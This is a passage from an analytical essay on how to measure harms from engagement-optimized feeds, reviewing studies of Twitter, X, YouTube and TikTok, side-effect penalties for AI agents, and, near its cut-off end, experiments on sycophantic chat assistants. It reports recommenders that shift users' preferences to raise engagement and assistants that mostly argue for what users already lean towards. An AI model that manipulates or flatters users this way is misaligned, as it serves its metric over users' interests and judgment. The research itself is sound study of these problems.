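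Deactivation is also a form of withdrawal. A person who leaves Facebook after ten years stops seeing the accounts they followed, but keeps whatever those accounts persuaded them of. That person also still lives among people who use Facebook, so the experiment misses any effect it has on everyone, such as making political campaigns nastier. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized trials rest on assumptions that social media can easily violate, especially when the outcome concerns a whole society. Allcott and colleagues also warn that closing Facebook for everyone could change how people get information and what the media cover.

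## Separating the objective's effect from what users seek

A chronological feed reflects whom people follow, but it shows everything those accounts post. Suppose a woman follows a columnist who writes both jokes and tirades, and the ranked feed shows her more of the tirades than a chronological feed would. The ranking may be exploiting her reflexes, or it may be picking the posts she would have chosen if she could follow the jokes and tirades separately. Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one gives the same number in both cases.

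*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that in early 2023, posts with no likes were 88% less visible in Twitter's ranked feed than in the chronological baseline. A ranking optimized for engagement would produce that result, but so would one optimized for enjoyment, because posts people enjoy tend to collect likes.

Separating the objective's effect from what users seek also requires comparing the system's feed with one built from what users want. That comparison depends on having a way to measure what they want.

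### Four measures of user demand

The accounts people follow are the simplest measure of what they seek. Epstein and colleagues asked American X users how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They then compared the values' order of priority, with 1 meaning that two orders match perfectly and −1 that they are reversed. Users' own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted from among those posts. The second figure was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans. So people follow accounts that broadly suit them, and X's ranking then selects posts that suit many of them less well. Follows are a coarse measure, though, and the X experiment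 of 2023 found that the ranking also changes whom people follow.

Likes, replies and viewing time are available for every post, but people also react to things they dislike. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about the opposing political side attracted especially many comments and angry reactions. The mismatch between replies and values that Epstein and colleagues found was clearest among Democrats, whose values correlated at 0.41 with those in posts they reposted but at −0.07 with those in posts they replied to. Those estimates come from only 961 actions by 149 people of both parties.

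Asking people to state their preferences avoids this problem, but they may give the answer that sounds respectable. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but engaged with unreliable sources. To reduce the pressure to look good, the researchers asked them to build a feed for a fictional person. The participants chose more reliable posts than an engagement-maximizing feed offered, and considered the result more satisfying. But what people choose for someone else may differ from what they would read themselves. The researchers also excluded people whose behaviour matched their words, so we can't infer from the study how common the gap is.

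People may also find it hard to say which of their wishes matter most. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), interviews drew out preferences that users had not written down unprompted, and the users approved them. They still did not prefer the feeds built from the interviews, apparently because the interviews showed what they wanted but not how they ranked those wants.

Considered choice is what people would want after thinking about their goals and noticing how they use the feed. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, call these wants "reflective preferences" and argue that people can't just state them, because they are often vague, conflict with each other and change with use. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts prompts people while they scroll. For example, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it offers to show fewer of them.

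In a 10-day trial with 15 people, those who were prompted to refine their preferences did so 11.5 times on average, while those who had to take the initiative did so 0.14 times. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49% of the feed in the prompted group and 20% in the other. Preferences recorded this way come closest to what "demand" ought to mean in a harm claim, but they are hard to collect. Software that suggests preferences may also create some of the preferences it records.

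### Three timelines for the same Twitter users

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, is the fullest attempt to add a demand-based feed to the usual comparison. In February 2023, they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 American Twitter users: the first ten in the ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in a shuffled order. For each post, they reported the emotions the author expressed, the emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also judged whether the author expressed animosity towards his or her political out-group (the other side), and reported how the post made them feel about their own out-group.

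| Outcome | Ranked feed minus chronological feed |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by authors, political posts only | +0.75 SD |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 SD |
| Readers' feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such posts | +0.06 SD |
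| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 SD |

The last two rows are the new evidence. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but they liked the political posts chosen by the ranking less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Time spent and stated preference therefore give different results for political posts, so a company can't explain the ranking's choice of those posts by saying that it merely finds what users would have asked for.

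Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the answers. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty posts each person had read, breaking ties at random. The posts in this stated-preference timeline were happier than those in the ranked one, and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile. Both timelines drew on the same posts for each reader, so the differences come from the rule for choosing posts.

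The timeline based on stated preferences was less hostile almost entirely because it contained less animosity towards the reader's own side, while the share of posts attacking the other side stayed about the same. It was less partisan mainly because it had fewer posts from the other side. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between this timeline and the ranked one. A feed that gives people what they ask for may therefore show them more political content they already agree with.

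So the result depends on which harm is measured. The ranked feed does worse on anger than a feed built from stated preferences, but it may do better at showing users more than one side. An analyst who used stated preferences as the baseline could therefore find that the engagement objective had reduced one-sided exposure.

Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favor of posts without out-group animosity. The resulting feed had far less hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. This version is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a better feed is possible, but it no longer measures demand alone, because the researchers' aim of reducing hostility helped choose the posts.

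The main limitation is the small pool of posts. Twitter's ranking had selected about half of the twenty, so respectful posts from the other side may have been scarce. The researchers assembled the third timeline from survey answers afterwards, so nobody used it as a feed. The study measured immediate reactions to individual posts, which may fade, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Participants may have misread some posts, but this is less of a concern because the language model GPT-4 also labelled the posts and the results were similar.

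### Following YouTube's recommendations without choosing

Another way to separate the system's effect from the user's is to remove the user's choices. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues did this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They used the viewing histories of 125 people, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. The news these people watched was mostly far-right for 93 of them and mostly centrist for the other 32.

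Four bots watched the first 60 videos in each real person's viewing history. For each of the next 60, one bot watched the next video in the history, one watched the top video in the sidebar, one watched a random video from the sidebar, and one watched a random video from the homepage.

On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot copying the real person. The difference was small for centrists and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a separate test, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right videos almost disappeared from their sidebar recommendations within 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects individual preferences and that recommendations play, "if anything, a moderating role".

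They calculate a user's preference as

preference = partisanship of the real user's path − partisanship of the recommendation-only path

The name is an overstatement, because the real user was also on YouTube and could click on recommendations, so neither the user's path nor the bot's shows what the user would have watched without them. Suppose a man would watch 10 partisan videos out of 60 if YouTube recommended nothing, but watches 25 because he picks the partisan recommendations. If a bot that always takes the first recommendation watches 15, the formula puts his preference at 10 (25 minus 15). The recommender then appears to moderate his viewing, although it has added 15 partisan videos.

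The experiment is good evidence against the popular claim that YouTube pushes passive viewers towards extremes, at least since the company changed its recommendations in 2019. It doesn't measure what the recommender adds for people who choose their own videos. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because every bot used the same recommender, and one trained for something other than engagement might have been even more moderate. The experiment also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and used only desktop histories.

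### The amplification paradox

Earlier audits found that bots that blindly follow YouTube's recommendations see increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos. However, studies of real browsing found that people mostly reach extreme videos in other ways, such as links from other websites. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to explain how an algorithm can favour extreme content without driving people to consume it.

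The simulation has 600 users, arranged from left to right, and 600 videos on five topics ranging from far left to far right. Each video has a utility for each user, which is how much that user values it. The far-left and far-right videos appeal to few users, while the more moderate ones appeal to many. For each user, the recommender finds the ten others with the most similar histories and suggests videos they watched, twenty at a time.

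Horta Ribeiro and colleagues first had users pick at random from the recommendations, as a simple bot would. Wherever users started, recommendations drifted towards both extremes. When users started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps.

They then had users pick videos with a probability proportional to utility. Users who started in the centre now rarely saw or chose far-left or far-right videos. Most people skip niche videos when they have a choice, and the recommender learns from the videos they pick instead.

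To decide whether the recommender amplifies a topic, the researchers compare how much of it a user watches with its relative utility:

relative utility = total utility of the topic's videos ÷ total utility of all videos

If far-right videos provide 30% of a user's total utility, that user is assumed to watch 30% far-right videos without a recommender, and only a share above 30% counts as amplification. In the simulation, consumption of the most extreme topics never exceeded the share assumed without a recommender.

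This baseline favors the recommender because it assumes that people without one could choose from the whole catalogue, when in reality they would not know that most of the videos existed. If a man discovers a far-right channel through a recommendation and loves it, the baseline does not count this as amplification, even if he would never have found the channel otherwise. The model also keeps preferences fixed and uses a single set of parameters. The paper compares it to an existence proof, since it shows that the two findings can both be true but not that YouTube works this way. The explanation depends on the content being niche rather than extreme, so it would apply equally to other niche content, such as videos about Japanese carpentry.

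The simulation weakens the common inference that if bots that click on everything drift towards extremes, people do too. The drift can disappear when someone chooses what to click.

### What blank accounts can show

Some audits remove almost all user input. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) created 120 artificial accounts on X and collected 9.8 million posts from their feeds in the weeks around the 2024 US election. Thirty of the accounts followed nobody, and none of the 120 clicked on anything.

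Among the 20 users whose posts appeared most prominently on the blank accounts, right-leaning users received 30% of the group's exposure and left-leaning users received 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%.

The account owners' preferences can't explain the imbalance, because the accounts were blank except for the interests X requires new users to select, which the researchers chose at random. Other users' preferences might explain it, because X could have been recommending whatever was popular that autumn. The figures also don't show how much of the material on X came from right-leaning users, so they don't establish that the ranking favoured those users beyond their share of that material.

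For the left-leaning and right-leaning accounts in the audit, Ye and colleagues used politically balanced accounts as the baseline. A chronological feed could not have served because, they report, about half of a typical For You feed comes from accounts the user doesn't follow, and those posts have no chronological equivalent. Following only 14 partisan news outlets, politicians and party groups was enough to bring in many more recommendations from the same side.

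Blank accounts are a sensible way to check what a newcomer sees, which matters to a regulator concerned with default settings. But we can learn little from them about someone who has used X for years, and we can't use them to separate what that person sought from what the objective added to their feed.

### Re-ranking hostile posts within X's own feed

Switching a feed to chronological order changes many things at once, as it did on Facebook in 2020, and the effects may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, instead kept X's ranked feed and moved only one kind of post, without needing the company's help.

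Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed and sent it to a server, where a language model scored the political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four features counted as hostile. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the intervention.

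The researchers ran two parallel experiments during the summer of 2024, each with its own control group. After three days of normal use, they pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a week in one experiment and added more of them in the other. A total of 1,256 people finished. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
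| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure, compared with control | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 points (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 points (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger while using the feed, from 0 to 100 | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and both nearly reach zero, so the true effects on warmth could be very small. Piccardi and colleagues note that average feelings towards the other party in the United States have taken about three years to cool by two points. The effects on anger did not show up in the survey after the experiment. Likes, reposts and time on X did not change significantly either, though the study may have been too small to detect modest changes.

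The experiment that reduced hostile posts is the cleaner test because it kept the same users, followed accounts and posts, and changed only the order. The other experiment added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, so it changed which posts were available as well as their order.

Even the cleaner test shows only the effect of adding a penalty for hostile posts to a ranking that otherwise still optimizes for engagement, so it doesn't measure the whole effect of X's objective. It also doesn't show that optimizing for engagement put the hostile posts in the feed. In this study, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

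Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter found that engagement-based ranking raises exposure to out-group animosity, and Piccardi and colleagues found that exposure to similar content makes people colder towards the other party. Together, these findings make it likely that the engagement objective does some harm of this kind. The findings can't show how much harm it does, because the studies defined hostile content differently and took place more than a year apart, on a platform that keeps changing its ranking. Piccardi and colleagues also studied only Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds were at least 5% political.

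### The attribution as a chain of differences

These comparisons can be arranged in a chain, in which each step changes one thing. Let Y be the average outcome for the same users over the same period, such as the number of hostile posts they see or how angry they feel. An analyst needs Y under four conditions, or "arms":

- Y(engagement), with the feed as it is.
- Y(demand), with the same posts and software, but ranked by a stated measure of what users want.
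- Y(time), with posts from followed accounts, newest first.
- Y(none), with no feed.

The total effect of the feed is then

Y(engagement) − Y(none) = [Y(engagement) − Y(demand)] + [Y(demand) − Y(time)] + [Y(time) − Y(none)]

The equation always holds because the Y(demand) and Y(time) terms cancel. The first bracket is the effect of the objective, which is the effect of optimizing the feed for engagement instead of for what users want. The second is the demand term, the effect of matching what users want more closely than a list of followed accounts can. The third is the whole effect of having a chronological feed at all.

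A bracket can be negative, so the brackets should not be read as shares of the blame. In the invented example, the ranked feed showed 20 hostile posts in every 100, compared with 9 for stated preferences, 12 for chronological order and 0 for no platform, so the brackets are 11, −3 and 12. Following users' stated preferences would have produced fewer hostile posts than chronological order, so those preferences can't explain why the ranked feed had more.

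Researchers can split a bracket by adding arms. An arm that keeps engagement-based ranking but penalizes hostile posts, as in the X experiment, would divide the first bracket into the part the penalty removes and the part that remains. The YouTube bot study doesn't measure any of the brackets, because it replaces the user's choices and keeps the recommender's objective the same.

The result depends heavily on how the analyst measures demand. If clicks are the measure, a feed that ranks by predicted clicks is already the demand feed, so the first bracket is zero whatever the feed does to people. A company that measures demand by clicks has therefore assumed its conclusion. Critics can make the opposite mistake by building the demand feed from people's most high-minded survey answers. They then blame the objective for every lapse from an ideal that few users would live up to on any feed.

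The demand term is also suspect when the system has influenced its inputs. The ranking may have selected the posts that users were asked about, as it did for half of the pool in the Twitter audit, or it may have changed what users want. In the second case, some of the objective's effect will be counted as demand, and a better survey won't correct this.

Finally, an outcome can be harmful even when the demand term is large. Ranking by the Twitter users' stated preferences still left in the attacks on the other side, and people who want an assistant to agree with them may be worse off when it does. A large term means only that a system serving those wishes would have produced the same outcome. Whether the company should have served them depends on what it owed its users.

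## When the system has already changed the comparison

An analyst builds a chronological feed from the accounts people follow, and a demand feed from what they say they want. If the system has spent years influencing those follows and stated preferences, part of its effect appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. In the X experiment, people kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed, which showed that this can happen. A simulation shows how large the error can get.

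### A simulation in which favouritism disappears

Lum and Lazovich simulate 100 accounts that differ only by chance. In every round, each account draws a random number from a bell curve and posts it. The number represents the account's current interests, so the most relevant posts for an account are those closest to its own number.

The platform favours some accounts for no good reason. For user i, it gives account j's post the score

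score = |vᵢ − vⱼ| − b × Iⱼ

and shows the posts with the lowest scores. Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the two numbers, Iⱼ is 1 for a favoured account and 0 for any other, and b is the size of the boost. If b is 0, only relevance counts.

Users have a 5% chance of following each account they see. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich measure amplification over the next five. They divide the number of times favoured accounts appear in the ranked feeds by the number of times those accounts would appear in chronological feeds, so 1 means no amplification.

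If the boost stays constant from the first round to the last, the measure shows no amplification, however large the boost. If the platform had treated everyone equally during the first 50 rounds, the same measure would show that a large boost gives favoured accounts about four times as many impressions as the chronological feed does.

To illustrate the result with invented numbers, suppose 10 of the 100 accounts are favoured, and the boost gives them 40% of the places in ranked feeds instead of 10%. If people follow accounts in proportion to how often they see them, the favoured accounts end up with 40% of the places in chronological feeds too. The ratio of their ranked share to their chronological share is then 40 ÷ 40, or 1. If they had not been boosted in the past, it would be 40 ÷ 10, or 4.

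Lum and Lazovich also changed the boost after 50 rounds at b = 1. When the new boost was small, the ratio fell below 1, as if the platform were holding the favoured accounts back. If a company repairs a biased ranking, the accounts it used to favour could therefore complain of bias and cite the ratio as evidence.

The simulation is deliberately extreme, since its users follow people at random from whatever the ranking shows them. Real users choose whom to follow, and find some accounts through friends or other websites. In the invented example, if only half of all follows came from the ranking and favoured accounts got a fair 10% of the rest, they would have 25% of the places in chronological feeds. The ratio would be 1.6, which is still far below 4. More generally,

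measured ratio = s ÷ [λs + (1 − λ)s₀]

where s is the favoured accounts' share of the ranked feed, s₀ is the share they would have without the boost, and λ is the fraction of follows that came from the ranking. A platform that logged how users found each account could estimate λ and make a rough correction. Outsiders usually can't.

Shared training data can also spoil an A/B test, even if nobody follows anyone new. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a treatment algorithm that leads people to engage more with recent posts. The control algorithm also learns from their clicks, so the control group's feed changes too. Brennan and Lin (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this "symbiosis bias" and found it in a large test on a global recommender system. Training each algorithm only on its own group's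 data reduces the bias but leaves both with less data.

### Preferences the system has shifted

Follows leave a record, but what people want is harder to reconstruct, and a recommender may have changed that too. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, is about such changes. The risk is greatest when a company trains a system to maximize engagement over a long period, because the system can then raise its score by moving users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

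Carroll and colleagues train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates a user's preferences and uses them to predict the user's next choice. Researchers can simulate the same user under a different recommender by adding each predicted choice to the history and repeating both steps.

Carroll and colleagues then need baseline preferences against which to measure the recommender's influence. One candidate is what the user wanted at the start, but people's tastes also change without a recommender. The other is the result of a "natural" shift, ideally how preferences would develop in someone who knew about all the content and could take it all in. No such person exists, so they approximate the ideal with a recommender that picks items at random.

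The size of a shift is then

shift = value of the chosen items under current preferences − value of the same items under baseline preferences

added up over time. They tested the idea on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew.

| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Value under initial preferences | Value under "natural" preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
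| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-term recommender is the best of the three by users' current preferences, but its recommendations were worth nothing by the preferences users started with. A company that measures demand by today's clicks would see only the 7.49. The penalty reduced that figure by about 30%.

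The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. Carroll and colleagues made some preferences more profitable than others so that the long-term recommender would have an incentive to push users towards them. The trained model also overestimated this recommender's score under initial preferences, giving 1.28 instead of the −0.08 calculated from the true preferences. It still ranked the penalized version above the unpenalized one, but a similar estimate from a real platform might understate the shift.

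### Who could object to "natural"

A random recommender removes the ranking's influence, but people still respond to what they see. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, random recommendations also shifted users' preferences, but in the opposite direction from the other recommenders.

A company could object that nobody would tolerate a random feed for long, so the tastes it produces are hardly the user's real ones. A woman who discovered opera through her recommendations, and is glad she did, could object to an analyst treating her love of it as suspicious. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless shifts. A critic of the company could also point out that the random recommender draws on a catalogue that creators filled with posts designed to win engagement, and that a user's "initial" tastes may have formed on another platform with the same objective.

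I don't think any of these objections rules out a random feed as a baseline, but they do rule out treating it as neutral.

 Its results depend on the catalogue and on how people react to chance, and an analyst who uses it should say so.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use "natural" preferences to train a system instead of judging one. A recommendation can earn clicks directly, because the user likes it, or indirectly, by changing the user so that later recommendations earn more. A path-specific objective counts only the direct route:

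score of action a = expected reward if the system does a, while the user's preferences develop as they would have under a default action ā

Suppose a recommender can show a man either cooking videos or angry political ones. The cooking videos get 5 clicks this month and 5 next month. The angry videos get 4 this month, but they make him angrier, so they get 9 next month. An ordinary long-term objective favours the angry videos by 13 clicks to 10. If we instead assume his preferences stay as they would have been under the default, the angry videos get 4 clicks in both months, and the cooking videos win by 10 to 8.

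The difference between 13 and 8 also matters for attribution. Five of the man's clicks came from a taste the recommender gave him. An analyst who treats next month's nine clicks as user demand attributes those five to him rather than to the recommender.

Experiments can't generally measure such effects over more than one step. Nobody can observe a person who has watched a month of angry videos but still has the tastes of someone who hasn't. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rely on simulation and extra assumptions.

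Their method also removes only the system's incentive to change preferences. In their simulation, users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed this drift without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues say the approach is safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, and suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable in this sense. The X experiment, in which seven weeks of a ranked feed shifted some political opinions, is modest evidence against that. A harm claim has to count a shift whether or not it served the system's objective, though that distinction may matter for blame.

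### The same choice in research on side effects

Researchers who train AI agents face a similar choice of baseline when they try to prevent side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. One approach gives the agent

reward − β × (distance between the actual state of the world and a baseline state)

where β sets the size of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three baselines. Each can misjudge an agent, as the table shows. The door example comes from a follow-up, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*.

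| Baseline | What it assumes | How it misjudges the agent | Equivalent for a feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | The world stays as it was when the agent began | A diner is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt. The agent would pay a penalty for the missing sushi, so it takes the dish away. | The user before joining |
| Inaction from the start | The agent never does anything | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase incurs a penalty, and the agent puts it back. | No feed since the user joined |
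| Stepwise inaction | The agent skips only its latest action | The agent opens the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, wind will break a vase unless the agent acts, so the breakage counts as normal and the agent has no reason to close the door. | The previous version of the feed |

Adding a forecast of delayed effects doesn't solve the door problem. The agent then incurs a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, but the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterwards.

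The example of the vase on the belt is less of a problem for attribution than for training, because the agent did save the vase and a harm formula with a utility function would record a benefit. The door example is more worrying, because comparing each update only with the previous version hides earlier damage in the same way. The 2020 paper recommends running the baseline from the start for this reason, which supports comparing a feed with a holdout that began at launch.

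Inaction can be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee inside would spill anyway, so a penalty measured against inaction gives the agent no reason to avoid spilling it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) concludes that the baseline should be a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues had instead argued in 2020 that it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent didn't cause it.

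For feeds, what happens by default is the better baseline for finding out what a ranking caused, while a safe policy is better for judging whether the company did what it should have. Someone must first defend the choice of safe policy, though. Neither paper offers a general way to choose between these baselines.

### One person leaving is not everyone leaving

All the baselines so far can be applied to one user at a time, but doing so is a mistake when a product's popularity affects people who don't use it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024).

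Researchers asked students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, then varied what other students would do. To encourage honest answers, they told participants that a randomly chosen offer could be carried out. The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) adds the averages that include nonusers.

| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
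| --- | --- | --- |
| The user alone | User needs $55 | User needs $47 |
| The user, after a request to all other participating students to do the same | User needs $39 | User needs $37 |
| All participating students, including the user | User would pay $24 | User would pay $6 |
| All participating students, with nonusers' answers included | Student would pay $43 | Student would pay $9 |

The average TikTok user thus wants payment to leave alone, but would pay for everyone to leave. Write u(1, X) for the welfare of someone who uses the app when a share X of other people do, and u(0, X) for the welfare of someone who doesn't. Then

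value of using the app = u(1, X) − u(0, X) = $55

value of the app existing = u(1, X) − u(0, 0) = −$24

Subtracting the second line from the first gives u(0, 0) − u(0, X) = $79. The average user would be that much worse off as the only one without TikTok than in a world where nobody had it. The figure for Instagram is $53. A study that pays individuals to leave includes this loss in its baseline, which makes the app look better, even though the app's popularity creates the loss.

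Students placed a positive value on the existence of map apps, so a general dislike of technology doesn't explain the results. But the exact figures are uncertain. Only 57% of people who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Participants put the chance of a mass Instagram deactivation at only about 45%, although those who thought a mass deactivation was more likely valued the platforms' existence even less. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, although 60% would have paid for everyone to leave for four weeks.

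These valuations concern the whole product. A TikTok with a different objective might also leave nonusers feeling excluded, so the $24 does not measure harm from the ranking. The collective baseline for measuring that harm would be the same app with a different ranking for everybody.

What people do instead of using a platform also depends on whether others leave it too. For *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 900 young American TikTok users in January 2025, when a national ban seemed possible. They asked participants how much they would value other apps if only they lost TikTok or if everyone did. For each app, the table gives the percentage who would value it more than if TikTok stayed, minus the percentage who would value it less.

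| App | Participant loses TikTok alone | Everyone loses TikTok |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | 13.9 points | 48.1 points |
| YouTube | 24.4 points | 41.8 points |
| Snapchat | Slightly below 0 | 14.8 points |

Snapchat is mainly for messaging, so it replaces TikTok only if friends move there too. A ban applies to everyone at once, so it would relieve people of the fear of missing out on TikTok, but it might send more of them to apps with similar objectives. Experiments that deactivate individual accounts can miss both effects, which shift the estimate of harm in opposite directions.

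### Producers write for the ranking

People who post also respond to the ranking. Stray and colleagues list journalists, politicians, creators and foreign governments among those who adapt when a platform changes its algorithm. Rival platforms may change their products too.

A test on a small share of users misses most of this adaptation, as Twitter's holdout did, because writers keep responding to the ranking that most users see. In the earlier example, hostile posts fell from 15 in every 100 to 12 once writers had adapted. In a test on 1% of users, the number would have stayed near 15 however long the test ran. Chronological, random and stated-preference feeds have the same limitation when researchers build them from existing posts, because people wrote those posts for the old ranking.

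Adaptation can also make automated measurements of content inaccurate. Stray and colleagues note that users commonly adopt euphemisms and codewords to keep platforms from restricting their posts. If a classifier doesn't recognize the new words, hostile content will seem to have fallen when people have only changed their vocabulary.

Stray and colleagues doubt that platforms ever reach a long-run equilibrium, and suggest that researchers may be able to estimate only short-run effects. An analyst should therefore state both the period a measurement covers and who had time to adapt.

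### Checks on a contaminated baseline

New users randomly assigned to a feed when they join have no history on the platform, but they bring habits from other apps, and the accounts they find may be popular because of the old ranking. They may also differ from people who joined ten years ago, so the result only shows how the feed affects newcomers.

A group of users held out of the system's ranking from launch, unlike Twitter's holdout group, should also get no personalized account suggestions, so that the suggestions don't shape whom its members follow. If the group gets a different learned ranking instead of a chronological feed, that ranking needs its own training data.

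A platform can take dated snapshots by recording whom users follow and surveying their beliefs when they join, then repeating both at fixed intervals. Suppose that at launch, 9% of posts by followed accounts are hostile in both the ranked group and the holdout. Two years later, the figure is 14% for the ranked group and 11% for the holdout. The ranking then accounts for about three of the five extra points. Comparing the ranked and chronological feeds of the same users would have missed this effect. The company has to start early because it can't survey users' past beliefs later.

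**Assignment by region.** Stray and colleagues suggest trying algorithms in one country at a time. If most of a region's users read local posts, its writers have a reason to adapt, and its users' friends get the new feed too. This comes closest to a collective baseline, but it needs enough regions. With six regions, there are only 20 ways to choose the three that get the new ranking, so even if those three turned out to be the calmest, chance alone would make them either the three calmest or the three least calm one time in ten. With five regions out of ten, the equivalent result would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. Posts that cross borders and events such as a local election can still distort the result.

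## Choosing the control group for an assistant

A feed chooses among existing posts, so a researcher can use the same posts in a different order as the baseline. An assistant writes each reply in response to what the user has just typed, so there is no existing set of replies to reorder. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, contrast assistants, which generate content on demand, with search engines, which filter existing pages. They add that a chatbot will probably give an affirming answer whether you ask if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter.

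Experimenters give similar groups of people different assistants, or no assistant, and let the conversations run. Swapping a single reply isn't enough, because a user who gets a different first reply will write a different second message, and after a few turns the two conversations may have little in common. The experimenters have to choose what the control group gets, and that choice changes what the experiment measures.

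| Control group | What the comparison measures | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No chat | Whether the assistant helps or hurts people who would otherwise decide alone | Combines the effects of agreement, information and extra time to think |
| Chat about an unrelated subject | The effect of discussing the topic, beyond that of chatting with software | Still combines agreement with information |
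| Standard assistant | The effect of making an ordinary assistant more or less sycophantic | Misses harm that the standard assistant already does |
| Neutral assistant that presents several views | The effect of agreement compared with impartiality | Impartiality is a poor standard when one of the views is false |
| Challenging assistant | The gap between agreement and opposition | Includes whatever opposition does to people |
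| Evidence chosen without regard to the user's view | What users lose when the evidence is picked to suit them | Somebody must know the truth to supply the evidence |
| Human answers | Whether the assistant agrees more than people do | Depends on which people |
| Web search | What the assistant changes for people who would otherwise look things up | Users' search terms are often one-sided too |

Web search is the natural alternative for many questions, but none of the experimenters discussed below assigned people to it. It also wouldn't be a neutral baseline. Batista and Griffiths cite research showing that people tend to search for something like "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would return broader results.

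### The standard assistant against no chat

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared a standard assistant with no chat. The researchers gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide money between savings and a stock fund, or how much tax somebody owes. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly gave them no chat, a chat of about three minutes with a standard assistant, or a similar chat with a more sycophantic one. Both assistants had the same instructions, except that the
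 sycophantic one was also told to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

The standard assistant was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning and 38% opposed it.

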